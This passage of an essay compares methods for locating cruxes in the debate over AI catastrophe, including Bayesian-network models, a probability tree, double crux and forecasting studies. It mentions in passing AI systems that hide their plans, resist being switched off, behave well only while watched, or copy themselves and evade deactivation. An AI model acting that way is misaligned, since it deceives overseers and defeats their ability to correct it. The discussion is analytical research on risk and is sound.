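The project did produce a smaller numerical demonstration. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Meyer, reproduces its layout. The demonstration calculated a risk from Carlsmith's six premises and then combined it with outside estimates, such as how often past technologies have transformed society. One estimate came from the "second species" argument, roughly that humans control the world because of their intelligence and could lose control to something more intelligent. This argument overlaps a good deal with Carlsmith's, so the two shouldn't count as independent.

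Meyer estimates that turning a single argument into a formal model by hand, as MTAIR did, takes 200 to 400 hours of expert work. He also says the project conducted structured expert interviews, but Manheim's post describes only internal trials.

### Meyer's attempt to automate the work

The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn a text about AI risk into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of claims connected by arrows, in which each claim has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of true or false answers to the claims that point to it. A claim with two incoming arrows has four probabilities, and one with three has eight.

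The system first has a language model write out the text's claims as an indented list in a notation called ArgDown. It then works out which probabilities the network needs and asks a language model to supply them from the text. The result is a file in a notation that Meyer calls BayesDown, which ordinary software can turn into a working network. Where the text has only words such as "likely", the language model has to choose a number.

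ArgDown can represent a shared premise. Part of the worried person's case from the first section might look like this:

    [Catastrophe]
      + [System gathers resources]
        + [System has long-range goals]
      + [System hides its plans]
        + [System has long-range goals]

The last label occurs twice, but the network contains only one claim with that name, so it works like an alias node. This prevents double counting only if the language model identifies the two passages as the same claim. If it labeled the second one "System has persistent objectives", the network would contain two separate premises. The risk is probably greater when people compare networks from different authors, because authors rarely use the same words for the same premise.

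In ordinary ArgDown, the indented lines are reasons to believe or doubt the claim above them. In Meyer's version, they are causes, which can reverse the direction of an arrow. For example, a system's politeness may be a reason to believe that it has good aims, but the politeness doesn't cause the aims, so a causal diagram needs the arrow from aims to politeness.

The direction of the arrows also affects how evidence adds up. If good aims tend to make a system both polite and honest, seeing one should lead us to expect the other. In a network with the arrows reversed, politeness and honesty would be unrelated until we learned something about the aims. Writers mostly give reasons for their beliefs, so the language model has to reverse many arrows correctly.

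Meyer tested the system on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it extracted the structure successfully and reduced weeks of work to minutes, though he calls the extraction "imperfect" and the validation "preliminary". The test was easy in some respects because Carlsmith states his premises separately, gives each a probability, and explains which depend on which. Meyer cites these features as reasons for choosing the argument. Good performance on it is fairly weak evidence of how the system would handle an ordinary essay with unstated premises.

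Meyer's thesis shows why the numbers need checking. Its summary of Carlsmith's argument, which Meyer attributes to MTAIR, gives the six premises probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, but only the third and fourth match Carlsmith's report. Meyer gives the product of these figures as about 5%, but it is about 6.4%.

A small example of BayesDown has a similar problem. It gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5%, but it also gives human disempowerment a probability of 20% and catastrophe a 95% probability if disempowerment occurs. Those last two figures alone imply a 19% chance of catastrophe. The example is only meant to illustrate the notation, and the mismatch is easier to notice in a network than in an essay, because anyone can calculate what the network's probabilities imply.

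### The AI Safety Camp tree

The 2026 project that Herrington led, at a research programme called AI Safety Camp, took a much simpler approach. Its online tool is a tree that divides possible futures into kinds. The team wanted a structure that people on every side could accept, so they allowed only statements that are true by mathematics. The basic one, for an event E and a set of possible worlds A, is

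P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not-A) × P(E | not-A)

The user chooses the event (existential catastrophe, for example) and a time limit. The tree then branches at four questions:

1. Does AI make the event more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
3. If it comes from a single one, does the system have an internal model of the danger it is causing?
4. If it does, does it expect the danger to happen?

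The answers to these questions define five kinds of future. The user gives a probability for each question and a risk for each kind of future, nine numbers in all, and the tool calculates the total risk.

The sensitivity function calculates how much the total changes relative to a small change in one number. For a risk at the end of a branch, this is the probability of being on that branch. For a question, it is the difference between the risks on its two sides, multiplied by the probability of reaching that question, which is 1 for the first question. Suppose the first question is whether AI makes catastrophe more likely, and someone puts the risk at 20% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Raising the probability of "yes" by 10 points then adds 1.9 points to the total.

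The crux function compares two people's estimates. In Herrington's example, A puts the risk at 10% in worlds where the danger comes from several AI systems, and B puts it at 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total risk estimate would rise by 2.2 points. Dividing 2.2 by the 5-point difference gives 0.44, so A must think there is about a 44% chance of being in such a world. That could come, for instance, from an 80% chance that AI makes things worse and a 55% chance that several systems are then responsible. If B adopted A's figure, B's total would fall by 2.4 points, so B gives these worlds a 48% chance.

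Agreeing on one number can widen the gap between two people's overall risk estimates. If A is more pessimistic than B on every question except one, where A is more optimistic, adopting B's answer to that question makes A even more pessimistic overall.

The tool also includes preset estimates for well-known people in the debate. An AI system generated these from public statements, and those people have not endorsed them, so a crux the tool shows between two people may not reflect their actual disagreement.

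### What the tree prevents and what it hides

The tree puts each possible future in exactly one branch, so the branches' probabilities can be added without double counting. Suppose instead that someone gives AI takeover a 5% chance and a disaster caused by competition between companies another 5%, and adds them to get 10%. A takeover that happened because companies were racing would be counted twice. To use the tree, people have to agree on which branch a future belongs to. Herrington admits that it's hard to define precisely when AI makes an event more likely, and that the team argued about it.

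A tree does nothing to prevent people from using the same premise on several branches. Suppose that A and B agree about how likely each kind of future is, and disagree only about whether people will notice and correct dangerous failures in time. A trusts people to do so and puts the risk at 10% wherever AI is making things worse. B has less trust and says 20%. With invented weights (apart from the 0.44), the comparison looks like this:

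| Kind of future | Weight | A's risk | B's risk | Rise in A's total if A accepts B's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make catastrophe more likely | 0.20 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Danger mostly from several AI systems | 0.44 | 10% | 20% | 4.4 points |
| Single system with no model of the danger | 0.12 | 10% | 20% | 1.2 points |
| Single system that expects the danger | 0.12 | 10% | 20% | 1.2 points |
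| Single system that has a model but doesn't expect the danger | 0.12 | 10% | 20% | 1.2 points |

A's total is 8.2% and B's is 16.2%. A single disagreement accounts for the 8-point difference, though the last column makes it look like one moderate disagreement and three small ones. Comparing the AI branches as a whole would show the difference but not the reason for it. If B came to trust people more, B would have to remember to change four numbers.

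The same problem affects how the tool handles uncertainty. Users can enter a range for each estimate, and the tool offers two ways to combine the ranges. The "worst case" setting treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. The "independent" setting treats them as 10th and 90th percentiles and draws each estimate at random, separately from the others. Herrington generally recommends the independent setting.

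Separate draws tend to cancel out, since one estimate will be too high while another is too low. Suppose that each of the four 10% risks in A's column has a standard deviation of 5 points, and ignore uncertainty about the weights. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of A's total is

5 × √(0.44² + 0.12² + 0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ 2.4 points

If all the errors go in the same direction by the same amount, the combined error is 5 × 0.80 = 4 points. This could realistically happen, because if A trusts people too much, A's estimate will be too low on all four branches. In that case, the independent setting makes A look much more certain than A should be.

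It also misleads people about what is worth investigating. Another function estimates how much settling one estimate would reduce the total uncertainty. If errors are independent, settling one of the small branches in A's column would reduce the 2.4 points of uncertainty by less than 0.1. Finding out whether people do correct dangerous failures could remove most of the uncertainty on all four branches, but the tool has no box for that question.

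### Objections to the choice of branches

Readers of Herrington's post mostly objected to the team's choice of questions. One thought it was basically irrelevant whether an AI system has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast takeoff will be, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another saw no use in the last two branching questions, and said their own estimate depended mainly on whether countries agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous development and on how difficult alignment is.

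A reply defended the question about internal models by arguing that the word "AI" also covers older programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A missile detection system with the power to retaliate could cause a catastrophe without knowing what it was doing, which is a different sort of danger from that posed by a system that does know. The reply also pointed out that users can set their own time limit. A later reply conceded that in any structure built for everyone, some parts will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

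The defence of the internal-model question is reasonable. The team says that thinking about it made them notice their assumption that dangerous AI systems would want to cause harm, and they now consider catastrophes caused by the mistakes of otherwise aligned systems much more likely than before. But a time limit still leaves the reader without answers about takeoff, governments and alignment techniques.

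The wish for neutrality doesn't explain why the tree leaves out questions like how difficult alignment is or whether countries will agree a strong treaty. A split on the treaty would be as safe mathematically as the branches the team chose, because countries will either agree one or they won't. Both questions also affect the risk on most of the branches, so they are the kind of shared premise that the tree can't currently show.

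### Trees and networks

A tree could include these premises as extra branches near the top, but it would quickly become unmanageable. Adding one yes-or-no question at the top of the AI Safety Camp tree would mean filling in the whole tree twice, which takes 19 numbers instead of nine, and adding three questions would take 79.

A Bayesian network avoids much of this because it can leave out connections between claims that don't directly affect each other. The probability of any complete set of answers is the product, over all the claims, of

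P(claim | the claims with arrows pointing to it)

A full tree of ten yes-or-no questions needs 1,023 probabilities, while a network of the same questions needs at most 40 if each question depends directly on no more than two others. This reduction disappears if almost every question affects every other.

Networks are harder to build and read than trees. Anyone can fill in Herrington's tree in a few minutes, whereas a full MTAIR model needs specialised software and a lot of explanation. A network can also give false reassurance, because the calculation treats two things with no arrow between them as having no direct connection, even if the modeller just forgot to draw one. Meyer handles correlations by first assuming independence and then looking for places where that assumption matters, so a connection that nobody thinks to check stays out of the model.

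Trees and networks also work well together. According to Meyer, Ross Gruetzemacher, who worked on MTAIR's elicitation methods, has proposed starting with a network, removing the least relevant claims, and turning the most important ones into short trees that forecasters can answer. To compare the optimistic case with the case for concern, one could keep the AI Safety Camp tree for the outcomes and attach a small network for the reasons. "People notice and correct dangerous failures in time" would be a single box with arrows to all four risks on the AI branches. A and B could enter their disagreement once, as different probabilities for that claim.

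## Finding the premises on which the two sides disagree

An argument map can show that both cases depend on whether people notice and correct dangerous failures in time. But somebody has to question optimists and worriers, or go through what they have said, to find out whether they actually disagree about this and whether being wrong about it would change either side's mind.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for two people who disagree, called double crux. Instead of defending their conclusions, they look for a claim that divides them and that would change both their minds. The procedure has five steps:

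1. They word the disagreement precisely enough that both would accept the same evidence as settling it.
2. Each person lists the claims behind their own view and keeps only the cruxes, the ones whose falsity would change their mind.
3. They compare lists and look for a claim that is a crux for both of them, and that one believes and the other doesn't.
4. Each imagines learning that they were wrong about this claim, and checks that their opinion on the original question really would change.
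5. They treat the claim as a new disagreement and start again, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Suppose Ana thinks it improbable that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and Ben thinks it probable. Ana's reasons are that companies lose money on faulty products and that people will discover dangerous systems before releasing them. She crosses out the first because she would still expect governments to act if it were false. Ben's reasons are that systems will have long-range goals and that nobody can read those goals from a system's inner workings. He realises that the second wouldn't worry him if ordinary tests could expose a system with bad aims.

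Both views therefore depend on whether tests will expose a system that behaves well only while people are watching. Ana thinks they will, because such a system would slip up somewhere. Ben thinks they won't, because a system capable enough to be dangerous would recognise a test. Each would switch sides if they were wrong about the tests. To investigate this, one person could train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether a team that doesn't know the aim can find it, then repeat the exercise with more capable models.

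A premise that both sides share is different from a crux between them. Ana and Ben both assume that people will build very capable AI systems. Ben would stop worrying if he came to doubt this, so it is a crux for him, but it can't explain why he disagrees with Ana, who believes it too. People can also disagree about something that isn't a crux for either side. Ana and Ben could disagree about how much money companies lose on faulty products, but settling that wouldn't change either one's conclusion.

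Looking for cruxes can also reveal overlap within one person's case. If Ben uses the worried person's three arguments from the first section, about resources, switching off and hiding, he will probably keep his conclusion after losing any one of them, so none of the three is a crux. But all three depend on the claim about long-range goals, which may well be a crux. When someone with many reasons says that giving up a single claim would change their mind, several of those reasons probably depend on that claim.

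### Value of information

Double crux suits people who either believe something or don't. Most people who think carefully about AI risk assign it a probability, and a single discovery will usually shift that probability a little rather than reverse their view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) measures such shifts using value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one.

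In their example, a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged out to 20%, she would already have a reason to say 20% today.

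The improbable answer would move her by almost 19 points and the probable one by less than 5. To combine these, Rosenberg and colleagues use the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Value of information is the improvement in her log score that she expects from learning the answer. Write C for the event and U for the catastrophe:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U | not-C), P(U))

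where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far an estimate has moved from q to p.

With logarithms to base 10, the example gives about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so learning about the event is worth about 5% as much. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their forecasters gave tiny probabilities, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%.

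An alarming event can have very little value of information if hardly anyone expects it. The median sceptic in their project would have gone from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems caused two disasters, the second about ten times as large as the first. But that sceptic gave the disasters only a 0.25% chance, and so expected to learn almost nothing from the question. (The crux function in Herrington's tree measures something else, namely how far one person's total would move if they adopted another person's number.)

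### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A journal article on it appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events over the next year or two. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

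The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly. In an earlier tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and the organisers expected everyone in the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith does. Its definition covered extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100. Survival as powerless dependants of AI systems would not count.

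Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, arguing on an online forum and talking in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and politicians had started to talk about regulation.

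Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lack of movement. At the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as that side did, though some participants still felt misunderstood. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group said that alignment is hard, that AI progress is fast, and that companies and governments have reasons to be careless.

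### Which questions would move them

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and also asked for forecasts of about an hour each on four questions. For each question, participants said how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each person should consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

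The table gives group medians for some of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in a row don't always average out as they would for one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
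| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
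| AI solves one of a few famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The most informative questions for each group hardly overlap. The concerned group would learn most from news about alignment and alignment researchers, and the sceptics from news about lethal technologies and harmful behaviour by AI systems. Several popular topics, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, had no value of information for the median member of either group. The mathematics question also did poorly, because if a machine solved a problem of that kind, the median sceptic would barely change their view and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried.

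For the median participant, the best single question, chosen separately for each person, was worth about 5% as much as knowing the outcome for certain in the concerned group, and about 10% as much among the sceptics. Probability theory limits how much sceptics can expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

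### The best shared crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also worked out how much each question would narrow or widen the gap between two people, for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was the first in the table. It asks whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach that finding by the end of 2030. (METR was then called ARC Evals.) For the pair in the middle of the ranking, who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael, the figures were:

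| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The organisers combined the two probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gave about 22%. Weighting the gaps after a yes and after a no by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.5 points (21.7 using the rounded figures in the table). The best shared crux is therefore expected to close about 5% of the gap.

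That 5% exists only because Blake and Yael disagree about the crux. If Yael uses her own 31.5%, her two possible estimates average out to the 22.9% she started with, so she doesn't expect to end up any closer to Blake. The expected gap shrinks because the calculation uses 22%, which gives more weight to the answer that would reassure her. If they agreed on a question's probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not change, however much the answer could move their estimates. This is the numerical version of the double crux rule that one person must believe the claim and the other must not.

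A yes would make both of them more worried but widen the gap between them, because Yael would move much further than Blake. Most of the expected convergence comes from a no, after which the concerned group would have seen years of progress without these abilities appearing. A yes can come at any time before the deadline, but nobody can be sure of a no until the end of 2030, so any early answer would push pairs like Blake and Yael apart.

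The wording is also somewhat ambiguous. All three abilities have to be present, but avoiding deactivation could mean something fairly easy, such as keeping spare copies on several rented servers, or much harder, such as breaking into a guarded data centre. Two people could therefore read the same test report in 2030 and disagree about whether the answer was yes.

### Cruxes that overlap

Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how the cruxes correlate, so we can't add up a handful of questions that would each close 5% of the gap to find how much they would close together. Participants gave their estimates conditional on one event at a time, never on two together. The organisers assume that the events are related. For instance, if METR finds dangerous abilities, it is probably also more likely that an AI system has written and released better AI software without permission.

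Suppose there are two events like the one in the value-of-information example, and learning about either is about 5% as valuable as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. If the events are independent once we know whether it will happen, learning about both is about 10% as valuable. If the two events always happen together, learning about both is still only about 5% as valuable.

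The ranking of questions that would be most informative to the concerned group shows some of the overlap. The METR question takes two of the top five places because participants answered it twice, first in ten minutes and then in an hour. Two others ask whether alignment researchers will become much less worried and whether experts will agree on a theoretical solution to alignment. Such a solution is one of the most likely reasons for the researchers to become less worried. The top five questions may therefore provide only about three separate pieces of information.

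For each group, the most informative question was whether people who think like them would change their minds by 2030. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, and the concerned group from whether most of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates. Neither group gave nearly as much weight to the other's experts. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that it would make no difference to them. That question would be expected to widen the gap between the median pair more than any other.

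Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were mostly treating their peers' opinions as a sign of what else had happened by 2030, rather than planning to copy them. That is sensible, but those opinions are likely to overlap with other evidence. If superforecasters become worried because METR finds dangerous abilities, a sceptic who updates once on the finding and again on the superforecasters' worry has counted the finding twice. The peers' opinion should add weight only as far as it reflects something the sceptic hasn't already taken into account.

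The answers also depended on how long people thought. The concerned group's median chance that METR would find these abilities was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant would have raised their risk estimate to 37% if two escalating disasters happened. With more time, the figure was 17%, so the disasters would now lower the estimate, perhaps because people would take the danger seriously after seeing them.

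There is little evidence that anyone is good at this kind of forecast, and people may not know how they will react. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered theirs during the project because of what governments were doing.

### A thousand years and a wider set of harms

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about longer periods and more bad outcomes from AI, namely extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a very large fall in people's satisfaction with their lives. The two groups were much closer on these questions.

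| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are also separate medians, so the sceptics' column doesn't add up. The concerned group expects any trouble to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

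Both groups nevertheless thought powerful AI was likely, with the concerned group putting the chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 88% and the sceptics putting it at 90%. This shared premise can't account for the gap. The groups disagree about what happens afterwards. Sceptics expect a long tail of tasks that still need people and slow progress in robotics. They put the chance that people develop powerful AI but don't use it widely at 20%, against 4% in the concerned group. They also doubt that AI systems would develop goals that give them a reason to kill everyone, or that killing everyone would be easy.

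The thousand-year totals of 30% and 40% don't quite show agreement, because the two groups may be thinking of different disasters. For the period before 2100, sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group to a collapse in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, but a chance 600 times lower to AI intentionally causing extinction (0.02% against 12%). The thousand-year totals don't support either side's view of this century. They do suggest that the sceptics are worried about AI in general, and several of them said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was high.

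### Reading the disagreement in what people say

The collaboration needed months of work from 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the disputed premises without asking anyone. They posted their study in December 2025 and revised it substantially in September 2026. They used episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests have included many prominent AI researchers and critics.

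Language models did most of the work. At each step, two models from different companies worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest said about AI and its effects, picked out the guest's conclusions, and listed the premises behind each conclusion. They labelled each premise as one of five types:

- factual: something is or was the case
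- forecast: something will happen
- causal: one thing leads to or prevents another
- definitional: what a word covers
- evaluative: something is good or bad

The models also added premises that the guest had left unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one of these.

Koçak and colleagues started with 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and removed the pairs in which both came from the same person, which left 9,182. They then used the models to classify each pair by whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The models classified 7,526 pairs as inconsistent.

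For those pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and sorted the contradictions into roots and derivatives. A disagreement is derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers settled another one, and otherwise it is a root. This is close to the premise-removal test, except that it removes a disagreement between two people instead of a premise within one case.

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, the two computer scientists at opposite extremes of the published estimates, shows why the distinction is useful. LeCun argued that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between them and classified only three as roots:

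- whether AI abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, so that people could recover from a failure
- whether the usual pattern, in which countermeasures follow new technologies, applies to AI

The other four disagreements, including one about whether engineers can reliably build obedience into AI, all derived from the disagreement about gradual progress. Counting all seven separately would therefore count that one five times.

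Even three disagreements may be an overcount. On both good AI systems and countermeasures, LeCun makes a claim that conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential risk allows no second chance. If Yampolskiy gave up that premise, both disagreements would probably disappear. The models treated them as separate because they checked whether settling one would settle the other, which is a weaker test than looking for what both depend on.

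### What kinds of premise divide them

Causal claims made up the largest share of root disagreements across all the contradicting pairs about existential risk. The table compares the shares with those expected if speakers disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
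| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Guests made many factual claims but disagreed about them only half as often as expected, while they disagreed about their few forecasts more than twice as often as expected. The pattern was similar for AI and jobs, where forecasts made up nearly half the roots of disagreement. For AI and personal relationships, speakers seemed to disagree more about values and definitions, such as whether companionship with a machine counts as real, but the sample was too small to be sure. Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal arguments each side uses.

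The 7,526 pairs are less evidence than they appear to be, because they all come from at most 193 conclusions, and one optimistic conclusion can appear in more than a hundred pairs. A guest's single odd claim about history can therefore count as a factual disagreement many times. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the conclusions, rather than of the pairs, and measured how much the results varied. The main pattern held. The excess of forecast disagreements was 15 points, with a 95% interval of 11 to 19, and the excess of causal disagreements was 11.5 points, with an interval of 6 to 17.

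The correction may still be too small. It treats each conclusion as a separate draw, but one guest often supplies several conclusions, and guests borrow arguments from one another. Sampling by guest would have been a stricter test.

The human checks were encouraging but limited. Two doctoral students, trained by one of the researchers, extracted the arguments from 30 summaries and then judged the models' versions. In late 2025 one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers improved the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. The second check used the same 30 summaries, so it was not an entirely fresh test. It also covered only the extraction of arguments, while the shares in the table depend on later steps, in which the models decide whether two premises conflict, what type of conflict it is, and whether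 it is a root.

Some of those decisions are debatable. The models labelled the dispute over countermeasures factual, but the two men could agree on the whole history of technology and still disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern. If many disputes are like this one, the true share of factual disagreements is below 19% and the share of disagreements about forecasts is higher than reported.

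Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and this host tends to invite people who like technical argument. The arguments they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Most of the paired speakers had never debated each other, and a short conversation might have cleared up some of the contradictions. The method can also pair a remark from 2018 with one from 2026, so some disagreements about the future may exist only because one speaker had seen eight more years of progress.

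### What the two studies have in common

Both studies suggest that people disagree about AI catastrophe mainly because they have different predictions and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less because they dispute current facts or want different outcomes. The studies also identify similar points of disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues list how quickly AI will far surpass people, whether systems will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society will respond. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether progress will be gradual and whether people could recover from failure. These points are close to the Checkpoints argument's premise that progress will be slow and to the claim that people notice and correct failures in time.

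The collaboration only weakly supports Koçak and colleagues' finding that values are not the main problem, although they present it as independent support. It asked for the probability of an event, and two people with opposite values can give the same probability. Even a deep moral disagreement would have had little effect on the forecasts, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. The podcast study is better evidence because guests were free to say what they valued, although they often didn't and the models had to infer it.

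The collaboration also found that the two groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence, which the podcast study could easily miss. The concerned participants were willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics preferred to ask how often similar things had happened before. Koçak and colleagues had no separate category for disputes of this kind and counted some of them as evaluative, which they acknowledge is a limitation. These disputes would affect almost every other premise, because how much an argument about goals or takeoff should change anyone's mind depends on what counts as good evidence.

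Neither study tests whether the disputed premises are true or whether settling one would really change anybody's mind, and neither measures how the premises depend on one another across a whole case. The podcast study counts how often a type of premise divides two speakers, so a disagreement that hardly matters to either of them counts as much as one that, if settled, would change both their conclusions. The collaboration does measure how much each answer would shift people's views, but only for one question at a time. Asking about pairs of questions would have helped, but 33 questions make 528 pairs, and each participant would have had to imagine every one.

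## How arguments come to depend on each other, and how to test for it

Nobody can ask forecasters about every pair of premises. But once both cases are written down, a reader can check each for the common ways one argument comes to depend on another.

### Common sources of dependence

Two arguments may depend on the same premise. For example, the concerns that AI systems might acquire resources and resist being switched off both depend on those systems having long-range goals.

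Two arguments may also use the same data. Suppose one researcher concludes from a public list of AI accidents that accidents are becoming more frequent, and another concludes from the same list that they are becoming more serious. If the people who keep the list have started looking harder for serious accidents, both researchers could be wrong for the same reason.

A shared method or instrument is harder to spot. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how the biologist Fitz-James saw it through both electron and light microscopes and used several techniques to preserve the bacteria. But the observations shared a way of preparing samples, and most scientists now think that the preparation created the mesosomes.

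A conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it depend on each other in this way. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty had six kinds of evidence that DNA could change one type of bacteria into another, including the chemical composition of the active substance, its molecular weight and the way it absorbed ultraviolet light. Critics replied that all six came from samples purified in the same way, which might contain up to 5% protein that no test of the time could detect. The conclusion was right, but the critics had a fair point that the six agreeing results were weaker evidence than six independent ones would have been.

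An expert's opinion may be based on arguments you have already counted. Suppose someone gives two arguments that AI risk is low and adds that a respected economist agrees. If the economist formed her view by reading those two arguments, her agreement is only evidence that a clever person found them convincing.

Sometimes arguments depend on each other because of what people choose to study or publish. If twenty groups test whether AI systems lie to their users, and only the three that catch one lying publish their results, readers will see three separate studies that agree. All three may be accurate, and the groups may never have heard of each other. Companies that publish only their reassuring tests create the same problem in the other direction.

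The hardest case to judge is when someone uses the same evidence to build a theory and to confirm it. Climate scientists face this when they tune a model by adjusting numbers that are hard to measure, such as how clouds respond to warming, until the model reproduces past temperatures. In 2013 the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued that scientists can properly use the same data to tune a model and to confirm it, contrary to the common view that they must test it on different data.

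In an invented example, model A has ten equally plausible settings and model B has fifty, and only one setting in each reproduces the temperature record. Before anyone looks at the record, a randomly chosen setting has a 10% chance of matching it in A and a 2% chance in B, so the record favours A by a likelihood ratio of 5. We can also use the record to choose each model's setting. But it would be a mistake to tune A to the record, leave B untuned, and claim a ratio of 50, because that treats A's setting as if it had been known beforehand.

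Steele and Werndl seem right about cases like this, but people who argue about AI rarely say what other settings their theory could have had. A worried person may treat misbehaviour in tests as a sign of bad aims, and good behaviour as a sign that the system is hiding them. An optimist may treat every fault that developers find as proof that they are good at finding faults, and a year without finding any as proof that there are few. If one result would raise someone's confidence in their view, the opposite result has to lower it, so neither person can count both results in their favour.

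### Twelve models that agreed

Shared assumptions can mislead a whole field. The philosopher William Wimsatt gives a well-known example in a chapter on robustness, his term for reaching the same result by several independent routes. The idea came partly from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Levins meant that every mathematical model in biology contains false simplifications, so biologists should build several models with different simplifications and trust the results on which they agree.

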